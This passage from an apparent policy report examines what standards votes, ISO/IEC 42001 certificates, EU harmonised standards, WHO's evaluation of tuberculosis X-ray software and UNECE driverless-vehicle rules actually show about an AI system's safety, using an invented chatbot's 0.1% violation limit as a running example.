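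Combining evidence about separate safeguards can make a system look safer than it is. Suppose the assistant's model gives a forbidden answer to one question in 1,000, and a separate filter misses one forbidden answer in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates suggests that one question in a million leads to a forbidden answer reaching the public. But the questions that make the model fail may also make the filter fail. If the filter misses one in ten of the forbidden answers the model actually gives, the true rate is one in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote different versions of the same program. Using several versions together improved reliability, but much less than if the versions had failed independently, partly because they tended to fail on the same difficult inputs.

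Combining a developer's good track record with a long test without failures justifies more confidence than either alone, but they expected no dramatic improvement. They also found that people usually combined such evidence informally and unconvincingly.

Doubt about a safety case's argument can matter more than anything the tests measure. Suppose a safety case gives the assistant's violation rate as one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that a key assumption is false and the rate is really 0.1%. The average over both possibilities is about 11 in a million, and about 10 of those 11 come from the chance that the assumption is false. Millions more clean tests that rely on the same assumption would hardly change the average, so the company would do better to spend the money on checking the assumption.

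## What standards bodies and certifiers check

In the company's claim about its invented assistant, a standards body endorsed the 0.1% limit. How much that should reassure anyone depends on what the body examined before it agreed. The same five questions help with any endorsement:

- What did the body endorse: a number, a testing method, an organisation's procedures, a product or the result of a test?
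- Who produced the data?
- How independent is the body of the company?
- Which version of the system, and which operating conditions, does the endorsement cover?
- What follows if the system fails?

The external body endorsed only the numerical limit set for the assistant. The company produced all the test data and the body never saw them, so the body's independence does not make the clean test result more credible. The endorsement does not cover any particular version of the assistant, since any assistant could adopt the same limit. If the assistant later breaks its rule in 1% of answers, the limit remains endorsed and the company loses nothing.

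### Votes at ISO and IEC

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has 170 national standards bodies as members. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) is its counterpart for electrical and electronic technology, and the two write AI standards together in a joint subcommittee. The ISO/IEC Directives (2026) contain their voting rules, which give extra weight to a committee's "participating" members, the national bodies that have committed to work on its drafts.

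A new project needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and normally at least four or five of them must also supply experts. The experts write a draft, and the committee usually circulates it for comment until the chair judges there is consensus. All national bodies then have 12 weeks to vote on it. If the committee makes technical changes after that vote, the national bodies normally vote again on a final draft, over six weeks. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

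Suppose a draft standard contains the assistant's 0.1% limit. Twenty participating members vote for the draft and ten vote against it. Ten other national bodies also vote for it. The draft passes, with exactly two-thirds of the participating members in favour and exactly a quarter of all 40 votes against.

Abstentions don't count, and neither do negative votes without technical comments. Excluding those negative votes discourages careless objections, but it works poorly for safety limits. A national body might oppose a limit of 0.1% because it considers 1,000 injuries a year too many. That is a judgement about tolerable harm, and the body would have to add a technical reason for its vote to count.

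ISO/IEC define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. It need not be unanimous. The committee's leaders decide whether opposition counts as sustained. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it. Opponents can appeal but have no veto.

Consensus on a standard shows that most participants can accept the text, which is useful if they will have to apply it. It doesn't measure safety, because voting on a text doesn't test the AI system. If every national body relied on the same company's data, their votes add no evidence about the system beyond those data. A committee may examine good evidence before it votes, and its experts may spot mistakes that a company missed. But the rules for approving a draft don't require test data, so approval doesn't show that anyone examined any.

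### Consent and last call at ITU

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for digital technologies. It has 194 member states and more than 1,000 other members, including companies, universities and civil society groups, according to ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025). Companies can therefore join ITU directly, whereas they take part in ISO mainly through national bodies.

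ITU calls its standards "recommendations" and adopts technical ones through a fast procedure called the alternative approval process. A study group first gives its "consent", meaning it considers the draft mature enough for approval. A last call for comments then normally lasts four weeks, according to ITU's *About AAP*. If nobody makes a substantive comment, the draft becomes a recommendation without a vote. A recommendation can therefore carry the name of a UN agency even though most of the agency's member governments never expressed a view.

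An ITU study group consented to F.748.44, a recommendation on benchmarks for large AI models, on 24 January 2025, and approval followed 51 days later, on 16 March. The project had entered ITU's work programme only in June 2024.

Governments can slow the process down. A change to the ITU's rules (ITU, 2006) let member states point out that a draft under final revision had acquired policy or regulatory implications. Such drafts belong in a slower procedure that gives governments the decisive say. A worldwide limit on AI violations would probably have to go through that procedure, while a list of testing methods need not.

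### Who issues certificates

ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone, and it states that nobody may use its logo in connection with certification. A company that calls itself "ISO certified" means that a separate certification body has audited it against an ISO standard.

ISO defines certification as an independent body's written assurance that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. Accreditation is another body's formal recognition that the certifier itself works to international standards. For certifiers of management systems, the relevant standard is ISO/IEC 17021-1. ISO's *How to become a certification body* notes that a national accreditation body usually grants accreditation. Global Accreditation Cooperation, an international organisation, provides the framework for these national bodies. It recently took over that role from the International Accreditation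 Forum (IAF) and a sister organisation for laboratories.

The accreditation body checks the certifier, and the certifier checks the company. Accreditation is evidence that the certifier knows how to audit, but the accreditation body doesn't test the company's AI system. Accreditation is voluntary in most countries, according to IAF's *What is certification*. An unaccredited certifier may be competent, but customers have no outside confirmation of that. Customers can look up accredited certificates in CertSearch, a public database.

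Companies choose their own certifiers, and ISO advises them to evaluate several first. Certifiers therefore compete for business from the companies they audit, which gives them a commercial reason not to be the strictest.

A certificate's value depends on the standard behind it. IAF distinguishes certification of management systems from certification of products and people. The assistant's company could seek a product certificate against a specification that included the 0.1% limit and a test plan. That certificate would at least cover the violation rate, but if the company wrote the specification, it would still have chosen the limit itself.

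Some standards can't be used for certification. ISO 26000, on social responsibility, offers guidance but contains no requirements. *It's crystal clear* (2010), from ANSI, the US member of ISO, explains that an auditor therefore has nothing to certify an organisation against.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 is the standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) describes management-system standards as governing how an organisation runs its processes overall, with risk management as only one component.

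An auditor visiting the assistant's company might find a written procedure for choosing safety limits, a manager responsible for them, records of the 1,000 answers and a plan for dealing with violations. The company could have all of these even though its test is too small to support the 0.1% limit. An alert auditor might question the test, but ISO/IEC 42001 does not set a violation rate for models, so two companies with limits of 0.1% and 5% could both be certified.

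The clean test covers only one version of the assistant, which the company may replace within weeks. The certificate adds some assurance about what happens after that, because a working management system makes it more likely that somebody will test the next version, follow up complaints and withdraw a product that misbehaves. But the certificate is for the organisation's management system, so it is still wrong to advertise "an ISO 42001-certified assistant".

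### The EU's presumption of conformity

European law gives some standards much greater legal force. The EU AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write these at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal if it accurately reflects the law. A provider that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume it meets the legal requirements unless they can show otherwise.

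The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* limits the presumption of conformity to the requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof". EN 18286, the first standard written to support the Act, covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires of a high-risk provider. Following it creates no presumption that the AI system is accurate or robust enough to meet Article 15. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything", which may be true of a provider's internal procedures.

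Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, providers of stand-alone high-risk systems in areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement normally assess their own compliance, with no outside body involved. Providers of biometric systems can choose self-assessment only if they have applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications in full. Otherwise, they need a notified body, which is an assessor designated by a member state.

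If the AI is a safety component of a product such as a medical device, the provider follows the procedure in the law for that product. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, explains that adding high-risk AI to a product does not automatically require assessment by a notified body. Manufacturers can still rely on harmonised standards instead if the product law allows it. Following a standard can therefore reduce outside checking.

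The standards are late. The Commission first requested them in 2023, before the Act became law. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, the quality management standard, on 12 July 2026 and that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October. The risk management standard was still a draft in May, when CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went to national members for comment.

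According to the 2026 regulation, delays to the standards and to the national arrangements for assessment made compliance more burdensome than expected. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply two or three years after August 2024. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing from June, reports that key deadlines have been extended by up to two years. Assessors are also scarce, so the regulation conditionally allows notified bodies that already work under certain product laws to assess high-risk AI in the products those laws cover, for 18 months from 27 July 2026.

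Probably none of this applies to the invented assistant, because a general chatbot isn't high-risk under the Act unless its provider intends it for a high-risk use, such as screening job applicants.

### The five questions applied

| Question | ISO/IEC standard or ITU recommendation | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Accreditation of a certifier | Presumption from EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is endorsed? | A text, which may contain definitions, methods or requirements | An organisation's AI management system | The certifier's competence | A provider's quality management system |
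| Who produces the data? | Whoever supplies evidence to the committee, if anyone does | The company, whose records the certifier audits | The certifier | The provider |
| How independent is the body? | Companies may help to write the text | Separate from the company, which chooses it | Separate from the certifier | Often no outside body checks the provider |
| Which version and conditions? | One edition of the text, and no particular AI system | The activities within the certificate's scope, not one model version | The kinds of certification within its scope | The provider's procedures for high-risk systems |
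| What follows from failure? | Nothing, unless a law or contract requires the standard | The certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate | The accreditation body can suspend or withdraw it | The presumption no longer helps, and authorities can order changes or impose fines |

A customer can't learn from any of these endorsements how often an AI system breaks a safety rule. Where anyone examines evidence about the system at all, it comes mainly from the company. That isn't necessarily disqualifying, since drug companies also run their own trials. But a drug regulator examines the results for each drug before approving it, and none of the bodies in the table has to do the equivalent for each model.

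The last row also depends on somebody noticing the failure. A certifier can withdraw a certificate if it finds that the company has stopped following its procedures. But the company would not necessarily lose its certificate if the assistant's violation rate rose while every procedure was still in place.

### Benchmarks without a pass mark

ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025) describes Recommendation F.748.44, which took 51 days to approve, as covering requirements and evaluation methods for foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The stated aims are consistency, transparency and comparability, so that developers can improve their models and buyers can choose between them. A company that used these methods could truthfully say that it had tested its assistant with methods recommended by a UN agency.

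The ITU recommendation's requirements concern a model's understanding, generation, reasoning, knowledge, reliability and robustness. The first four are abilities, and a model that reasons very well can still give dangerous instructions. The recommendation also covers test datasets and tools, and both automated and manual evaluation. Its table of contents lists no clause on a safety limit.

A companion recommendation, F.748.77, sets out a general workflow for assessing such models. CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models* reports that ITU approved it in December 2025 and published it in March 2026. According to ITU, its criteria include accuracy, reliability and security. Listing security as a criterion does not set a limit on how many violations are acceptable.

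ISO/IEC's *Overview of differentiated benchmarking of AI system quality characteristics* (TR 42106, 2026) gives a reason for not fixing numerical thresholds. It defines a benchmark as a "reference point against which comparisons can be made" and notes that suitable reference values differ widely between systems and uses. For example, a company might estimate people's disposable income with a simple model to choose which advertisements to show them, while a bank might estimate it with a large neural network to decide on housing loans. An error rate that hardly matters to the advertiser could lead the bank's customers to lose their homes.

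TR 42106 examines whether organisations could set different targets depending on a system's complexity and context of use. Its three case examples are a system that recommends training to employees, one that recognises what a user wants, and one that generates clinical pathways (plans for treating patients). It reports that existing frameworks have gaps that prevent them from guiding such choices.

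ISO/IEC TR 42106 cannot impose a limit because it is a technical report, and the ISO/IEC Directives don't allow technical reports to contain requirements, recommendations or permissions. A company's claim to "comply with ISO/IEC TR 42106" therefore doesn't show that it has met any requirement. Publishing a technical report takes a simple majority of the participating members voting.

No international AI standard appears to set a numerical limit on how often a general-purpose model may break a safety rule. The closest is AILuminate's 0.1% threshold, but a chatbot that exceeds it only gets a lower grade. International bodies have addressed performance more directly in narrower fields, as the World Health Organization did for tuberculosis software and a UN commission for driverless vehicles.

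### The case for endorsement, and three objections

A standard that sets no numerical threshold can still make safety claims easier to compare by giving companies the same definition of a violation and the same unit for counting it. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' own safety frameworks often don't even define risk explicitly. International risk-management standards have a mature vocabulary, and organisations that follow them are expected to justify their criteria. To explain its 0.1% in those terms, the assistant's company would have to say how many injuries it considered tolerable.

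Drafting in committee also puts a text in front of people outside the company that first proposed it. ISO says its members share drafts with the widest possible range of national stakeholders and base the national vote on their comments. When a law relies on the standard, as in the EU, companies know what they have to do and regulators have specific requirements to enforce.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that AI standard-setting was "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". It wanted the public to know which employers and clients the experts represent, and to have access to the minutes of JTC 21, the CEN-CENELEC committee that writes the AI standards. Drafting is largely closed to outsiders. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) notes that all ongoing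 projects are subject to confidentiality requirements.

The European Commission replied that it monitors the work closely and assesses each standard before giving it legal effect. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in the committee, and about a dozen reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. Member states and the European Parliament can also formally object to a standard after it is published. The consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

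These are real safeguards, but they don't resolve the complaint about balance. The Commission had told the campaigners that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. It receives reports from CEN and CENELEC on how they encourage participation, which is weaker evidence than a list of who took part. It also says it can't interfere in the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements. In an April letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman considered that important questions about transparency remained, given that harmonised standards are part of EU law.

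The case closed on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration, according to correspondence in the case file (European Commission, 2026). The finding clears the Commission's conduct, but it doesn't establish that the committee was balanced, or that a standard is lax because company employees helped to write it. Companies employ many of the people who understand these systems, so excluding their employees would lose much of that expertise. Publishing the experts' affiliations would have far fewer drawbacks and would let outsiders judge for themselves.

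Standards are slow to develop and update. The default comment and voting periods at ISO and IEC total 38 weeks, excluding drafting time. A first edition can then stand for up to five years before its committee has to review it, and each later confirmation can extend it by up to 12 more years. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that risk-management standards were not designed for frontier AI and don't keep pace with it.

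Committees can move faster. They can begin a revision at any time, and ISO and IEC can publish a provisional specification by a simple majority when the market needs one urgently. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* announced that delayed AI standards could skip the final formal vote if the first vote was positive. Comments from the first vote then have to wait for the next version, so a flaw that a member spots at that stage may still be published. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary. Speed matters more for lists of known attacks, which can be out of date within months, than for definitions and statistical methods, which change slowly.

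The most serious objection is that companies meet standards by following good procedures, while the public is exposed to how their systems actually behave. Defenders can rightly answer that behaviour changes with every version, so someone has to make sure the testing continues, and that no single limit suits both an advertising tool and a loan system. Neither point is a reason to leave test quality out of a standard, since the rule of three is the same for a bank and an advertiser. A standard could require every company that reports a violation rate to publish the number of independent tests, the share of violations its judge catches and the resulting upper bound, and leave regulators to set the limit for each use. The assistant's company would then have to print "at most 0.30%, if the answers were independent" beside its endorsed limit of 0.1%.

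## Two international decisions: tuberculosis software and driverless vehicles

In June 2025, the World Health Organization (WHO) named six AI products that had met its performance standards after an outside organisation tested them. The products check chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis (TB), and WHO judged them by their measured error rates. ISO, IEC and ITU have not gone this far with any of their AI standards. A year later, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted requirements for driverless vehicles that rely mainly on manufacturers' procedures and arguments.

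### Sorting X-rays with a cut-off score

About 10.7 million people fell ill with TB in 2024 and 1.23 million died of it, according to *Bridging the analog divide*, a paper on X-ray screening. More than 80% of people with TB don't report a cough lasting over two weeks, the most common reason for referring somebody for a test. Chest X-rays can detect TB in many of these people, but many places have too few trained staff to read the images.

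Computer-aided detection (CAD) software gives each digital X-ray a score for how strongly it suggests TB. A health programme chooses a cut-off, and people whose X-rays score above it are given a confirmatory test, usually of their sputum.

Two rates describe how well this works. Sensitivity is the share of people with TB whom the software refers, and specificity is the share of people without TB whom it doesn't refer. Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity and reduces specificity, because the software then refers more people both with and without TB. Any program can reach 100% sensitivity by referring everybody, so neither rate means much without the other.

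The results also depend on how common TB is. According to WHO, fewer than 5% of people in screened populations have TB, compared with 10% to 20% of patients whom clinics sort by symptoms. Suppose 10,000 people have X-rays read by software with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity.

| | Screening, 1% have TB | Clinic patients, 15% have TB |
|---|---|---|
| People with TB referred | 90 | 1,350 |
| People with TB missed | 10 | 150 |
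| People without TB referred | 2,970 | 2,550 |
| Share of those referred who have TB | 1 in 34 | about 1 in 3 |

Missing 10% of cases is less lax than it sounds beside the invented assistant's limit of 0.1%, because the 10% is a share of only the people who have TB. As a share of everybody screened, it is 0.1% in the first column. A missed case also leaves a person roughly where they would have been without screening, apart from any false reassurance, whereas a forbidden answer from the assistant can create a new danger.

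### How six products met WHO's standard

WHO (2021) first recommended that this type of software "may be used in place of human readers" for people aged 15 and over. The recommendation was conditional, and WHO rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* explains how its guideline group reached that decision. The group considered independent evaluations of the three products that had a CE mark (a sign of conformity with European rules) by January 2020. Its members didn't know which results belonged to which brand. Each product's cut-off was the score at which it detected 90% of people with laboratory-confirmed TB. The group then compared the software's specificity at that cut-off with the accuracy of people who had read X-rays in the same studies.

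The 90% sensitivity was therefore chosen rather than measured. Setting a cut-off this way requires already knowing which people have TB, so the evaluation shows how many false alarms a program produces at 90% sensitivity in the group tested. It doesn't show that the same cut-off would catch 90% of cases elsewhere.

Accuracy varied a good deal between settings, for both the software and the human readers. The group couldn't combine the evaluations into a single estimate, so it compared the ranges, found that they overlapped substantially, and concluded that software and people differed little. Overlapping ranges are rather weak evidence for this. If human readers had a specificity of 50% in one country and 80% in another, and a program had 40% and 75%, the ranges would overlap a great deal even though the program was worse in both countries. The group did point out, in support of the software,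 that in many clinics the person reading the X-ray has no training in radiology and may be less skilled than the readers in the studies.

This limit is set by comparison, like most of AILuminate's grades. WHO's summary contains no estimate of how many missed cases would be tolerable. For later products, WHO required an external validation showing performance "not inferior" to that of the products it had already reviewed. Statisticians testing for non-inferiority normally state a margin, the largest shortfall they will still count as equivalent. In the summary, WHO doesn't state a margin or specify whether a new product must match the best of the three earlier products or only the weakest.

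By 2024, all three products had newer versions and many other brands were on sale. WHO invited manufacturers to submit their software for independent evaluation. EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), an announcement republished in a patient newsletter, reports that the Foundation for Innovative New Diagnostics (FIND), a non-profit in Geneva, assessed the products on its own validation platform. WHO's technical advisory group on TB diagnostics considered the results in January 2025 and decided that six products met the standard for people aged 15 and over.

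FIND keeps a library of almost 20,000 X-rays for such tests, drawn from several countries in five of WHO's regions (Arentz and Ruhwald, 2025, *FIND Validation Platform chest radiography datasets for independent CAD evaluation in tuberculosis*). FIND doesn't share the images with developers, which makes it hard to train a product to pass the tests. MLCommons hides its official prompts for the same reason. But FIND's images come from published studies, so a buyer might still ask whether any developer has already used them. Arentz and Ruhwald also don't report how FIND sampled the images or how many came from each site.

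The whole library has 20,000 images, but the test behind the 2025 decision may not have used all of them. The precision of a sensitivity figure depends on the number of people with TB, not on the number of X-rays. If a test includes 200 people with TB and the software refers 180 of them, its sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 85% to 93%. If only 20 of those people also have HIV and the software refers 18, its sensitivity for them is also 90%, but the interval widens to about 70% to 97%, so a product can pass overall with little evidence about one group of patients.

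Evidence supports looking at those groups separately. *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis*, which was not part of WHO's process, compared 12 products with two human readers. Six did as well as the expert reader, but most of the 12 performed significantly worse on people who had had TB before. The make of X-ray equipment also affected the performance of some products. Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, a review co-authored by a WHO official, that previous TB or chronic lung disease can cause false alarms. TB can also look unusual on an X-ray in older people and people with HIV, which affects sensitivity.

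The announcement that EATG republished does not give sensitivity, specificity or sample size. It also omits the number of products that failed, which matters to buyers because when many borderline products are given the same test, some are likely to pass by luck. The details are in FIND's report on the products' performance, which WHO published as an annex to its policy statement, *Use of computer-aided detection software for tuberculosis screening* (2025). FIND's report is more than 50 pages long and gives separate results for screening in communities and in health facilities.

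FIND is independent of the manufacturers, which matters most here, but it is less independent of the body that made the decision, because one member of the advisory group that judged FIND's results works for FIND. That tie is much weaker than a manufacturer's would be.

### Why Manila moved its cut-off twice

A product that meets WHO's standard can reach the required accuracy at some cut-off, but WHO doesn't tell countries which one. Nguyen and colleagues report that WHO advises each programme to choose a sensitivity target and then use data from its own population to find the cut-off that meets it. They call this a programmatic decision because a lower cut-off finds more cases but also requires more laboratory tests, and some places can't afford many.

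*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a screening campaign run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières in Tondo, a district of Manila. In November 2022, the team introduced version 7 of CAD4TB, a product of the Dutch company Delft Imaging. Until then, radiologists on site had referred 35% of the people they screened. The team looked back at that period and chose a cut-off of 25, which would have produced the same referral rate.

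| Cut-off | Share of people referred | Confirmed TB, as a share of people screened |
|---|---|---|
| 25, for the first two weeks | 37.5% | Not reported separately |
| 28, for about eight months | 32.6% | 4.9% |
| 32, from then on | Below 25% | 4.2% |

The team raised the cut-off to 28 when referrals were higher than planned, then to 32 after looking at the data and consulting the people involved. Over the year, the campaign screened 14,739 people and found 633 cases.

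After the cut-off rose from 28 to 32, there were at least 76 fewer referrals and seven fewer confirmed cases for every 1,000 people screened. The higher cut-off may have missed those seven cases, or the people screened in the later months may have had less TB. The figures can't show which explanation is right, because the programme didn't test people below the cut-off and so couldn't count the cases among them.

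So the team never learned the software's sensitivity in Tondo. It adjusted the cut-off to suit the number of people it could refer and what staff found workable. There is a case for this, because measuring sensitivity requires screening many people. To estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points, a programme needs about 140 people with TB. At Tondo's rate of 4.3%, it would have to screen more than 3,000 people and take sputum from all of them, including those whose X-rays looked clear. At a rate of 1%, it would have to screen about 14,000.

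*The rise of artificial intelligence reading of chest X-rays*, an overview of the field, acknowledges that some sites lack the data and resources to choose a cut-off well. Leaving the choice to users is right in principle because no single score suits every population. But the places with the fewest radiologists may be the least able to set a cut-off, even though they have the most to gain from the software.

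A cut-off also applies only to one version of one product. A score of 32 in the next version of CAD4TB could pick out a different group of people. WHO reviewed version 6, among other products, for its 2021 recommendation, while the campaign in Tondo used version 7. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want programmes to record which version they use and check the cut-off again after any substantial update.

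### "Approved", "recommended" and prequalified

At the front of the policy statement, WHO warns that mentioning a product does not mean that it is "endorsed or recommended by WHO in preference to others" of a similar kind. But the announcement begins by stating that WHO "is approving" six products. It carries a Geneva dateline and quotes the director of WHO's TB programme, so the wording may well be WHO's own, and it is understandable that newspapers and patient groups repeated it. DeepTek (2025), an Indian manufacturer, announced that its product had gained a "WHO Recommendation".

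The disclaimer appears among several general ones, next to a sentence about borders on maps, and WHO probably didn't write it with these products in mind. Read literally, it rules out only a preference for the named products over similar ones that WHO didn't name, which is compatible with finding that six products met a standard. WHO recommends a type of software under certain conditions and has found that six products of that type perform well enough. Clinton Health Access Initiative (2026) announced agreements to supply two of the six to public and non-profit buyers in 138 countries, and carefully wrote that WHO had "identified six products meeting its performance standards".

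Describing the software as "approved" rather than as having "met the standard" makes it easy to overlook the conditions on WHO's recommendation. WHO doesn't yet recommend the software for children under 15, whose TB often looks different on an X-ray. The 2021 recommendation covers ordinary front or back views on digital X-rays, and only for TB of the lungs. Everybody who screens positive still needs a confirmatory test before treatment.

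WHO assesses individual products through a separate programme called prequalification. Stop TB Partnership explains that, for laboratory TB tests, prequalification builds on WHO's recommendation of a class of tests by examining each brand's quality, safety and performance. WHO opened the programme to TB software in 2026 as a pilot. WHO's *Prequalification of Medical Devices* limits eligibility to products that have been "endorsed through policy assessment", so WHO uses the word "endorsed" here although its disclaimer avoids it.

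Prequalification covers much more, judging by a draft specification from WHO (2024). A manufacturer would have to identify the exact version of its algorithm, show that a regulator had authorised that version for sale, and justify relying on any evidence from an earlier one. WHO would also review quality management, cybersecurity, unresolved bugs and past recalls. It would carry out surveillance audits and delist products that no longer complied. The draft does not cover whether the software improves people's health in a given country, which WHO considers a question for health ministries and their own studies.

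In August 2025, WHO (2025) also released target profiles that describe what developers of any kind of TB screening test should aim for. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully claim that its product meets WHO's targets, that it met WHO's standard in the 2025 evaluation, or that WHO has prequalified it. Of these, only prequalification involves continuing audits.

### Rules for vehicles without a driver

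On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), adopted a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation on automated driving systems. They are the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) lists Canada, China, Japan and the United States among the supporters, and reports that the forum updated ninety existing vehicle regulations to fit the new ones.

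A manufacturer must show that its system poses no unreasonable risk, and the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This is stricter than Waymo's published comparison, which uses average drivers, including those who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. If careful drivers have a third fewer crashes per mile than average drivers, a driverless car with 20% fewer crashes than average would not meet the standard.

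The comparison is also harder to check. Crash records don't separate competent and careful drivers from the rest, so nobody can look up their crash rate. The alternative is to describe how such a driver would behave in a given situation. Suppose a regulator assumes that the driver starts braking after 0.75 seconds and then slows by 7.5 metres per second every second. At 72 km/h, the car travels 15 metres before the driver brakes and another 27 metres before it stops. If a pedestrian steps out 45 metres ahead, the careful driver stops in time, so a driverless car has to stop as well. At 35 metres, the careful driver hits the pedestrian at about 36 km/h. A driverless car that did the same would be as safe as the careful driver, even though a computer that reacted almost at once could have stopped.

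If the regulator had assumed a reaction time of one second, the careful driver would also have hit the pedestrian at 45 metres. A standard written in words can therefore still depend on a number that someone has to choose when applying it.

It is also unclear whether "at least as safe" applies to the average over all journeys or to each situation. A driverless car might crash less often than a careful driver overall and yet make mistakes that no careful driver would make, such as driving into a flooded underpass. An average would hide this. Requiring the car to match a careful driver in every situation would prevent such mistakes, but could also keep a car off the road that would save many lives.

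### What manufacturers have to show

The manufacturer sets out its evidence in a safety case, which must show that the system can safely perform the whole driving task. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposed Global Technical Regulation, lists the other main requirements. The manufacturer must have a safety management system and test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads. After release, it must monitor its vehicles and report on them.

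A safety management system consists of the company's procedures for finding hazards, deciding what to do about them and learning from incidents. Auditors can check whether these procedures exist and whether staff follow them. The audit resembles certification of an AI management system under ISO/IEC 42001, but the manufacturer must also make a safety case for a particular driving system, so a company with excellent procedures should still fail if its car is dangerous.

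Each testing method makes up for a weakness in the others. A simulator can run millions of near-collisions without hurting anybody, but its results depend on how accurately it models tyres, sensors and other people's behaviour. On a track, the physics is real, but testers can stage relatively few situations and the pedestrians are usually dummies. Road testing includes situations nobody thought to simulate, but dangerous ones are rare. A manufacturer can also use one method to check another. If a car takes 42 metres to stop in the simulator and 48 metres on the track, the simulated near-collisions need correcting before anyone relies on them.

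Monitoring after release can reveal failures too rare to appear in testing. It also matters because manufacturers change the software in cars already on the road.

### Why the rules contain few pass marks

Japan's representative, a co-chair of the group that worked on the rules, told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts "rely more on" the safety management system, according to session reports on GlobalAutoRegs. The forum's older regulations deal with things like brakes and lamps, for which a laboratory can measure one quantity and compare it with a limit, but driving is too varied for such a test. If a regulator listed 100 test situations and failed any car that crashed in one of them, manufacturers could tune their cars to the list, and a car that passed all 100 might still fail in a situation not on it. The UN Regulation also covers cars, buses and lorries, and a list written for robotaxis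 in city centres would be a poor fit for lorries on motorways.

These are good reasons for not relying on a fixed list of tests, but they don't explain why there is no number for the overall level of risk. Aviation regulators also accept structured arguments from manufacturers, but they still limit catastrophic failures to one per billion flight hours. Without such a figure, each manufacturer has to propose what counts as a reasonable risk, and an authority has to decide whether to accept it. Two authorities could accept quite different crash rates under the same text. However, checking whether vehicles met a published limit on deaths would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

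Some of these gaps may close later. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a May 2026 list of outstanding work, which includes system updates and thresholds, the practical side of monitoring, and whether countries recognise each other's approvals. The drafters were also preparing a guidance document with explanations and examples, although it can't create new obligations. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the rules but called them a beginning "rather than the definitive validation of this technology".

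### Who approves a vehicle

The forum doesn't approve vehicles. It adopted two texts because its members belong to two different agreements, under which different people do the checking.

Under the 1958 agreement that governs UN Regulations, a manufacturer asks the approval authority of a country that applies the regulation to approve a type of vehicle. The authority examines the evidence and grants or refuses approval. Other countries that apply the same regulation generally have to accept the approval. A passenger's safety in one country may therefore depend on how carefully an authority in another country read the safety case.

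Global Technical Regulations are made under a 1998 agreement. The United States and China are parties to it but not to the earlier agreement. Manufacturers cannot get vehicles approved directly under these regulations. Each country that votes for one agrees to consider adopting it into national law, and countries that adopt it enforce it in their own way. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the government can investigate and order recalls afterwards. Countries can also add requirements. According to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs, one delegate told the forum's working party on automated vehicles about a national regulation based on the draft, with "additional and more detailed provisions".

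Depending on the country, the claim that a car "meets the UN's rules for driverless vehicles" could therefore mean either that a government authority examined the safety case before the car went on sale, or that the manufacturer declared its own compliance with a national law derived from the UN text.

### What a buyer or a passenger can conclude

| | TB software that met WHO's standard | Vehicle type approved under the UN Regulation |
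|---|---|---|
| Who produced the main evidence | FIND, with X-rays that it doesn't share with developers | The manufacturer |
| What a user can conclude | The product sorted those X-rays accurately enough at some cut-off | An authority accepted the manufacturer's case that the risk is not unreasonable |
| What a user cannot conclude | That it will catch the same share of cases locally, in children or after an update | That the vehicle's crash rate is below any stated figure |
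| What remains to be done | Calibrate the cut-off and confirm every positive result | Monitor the vehicles in use and act on what they reveal |

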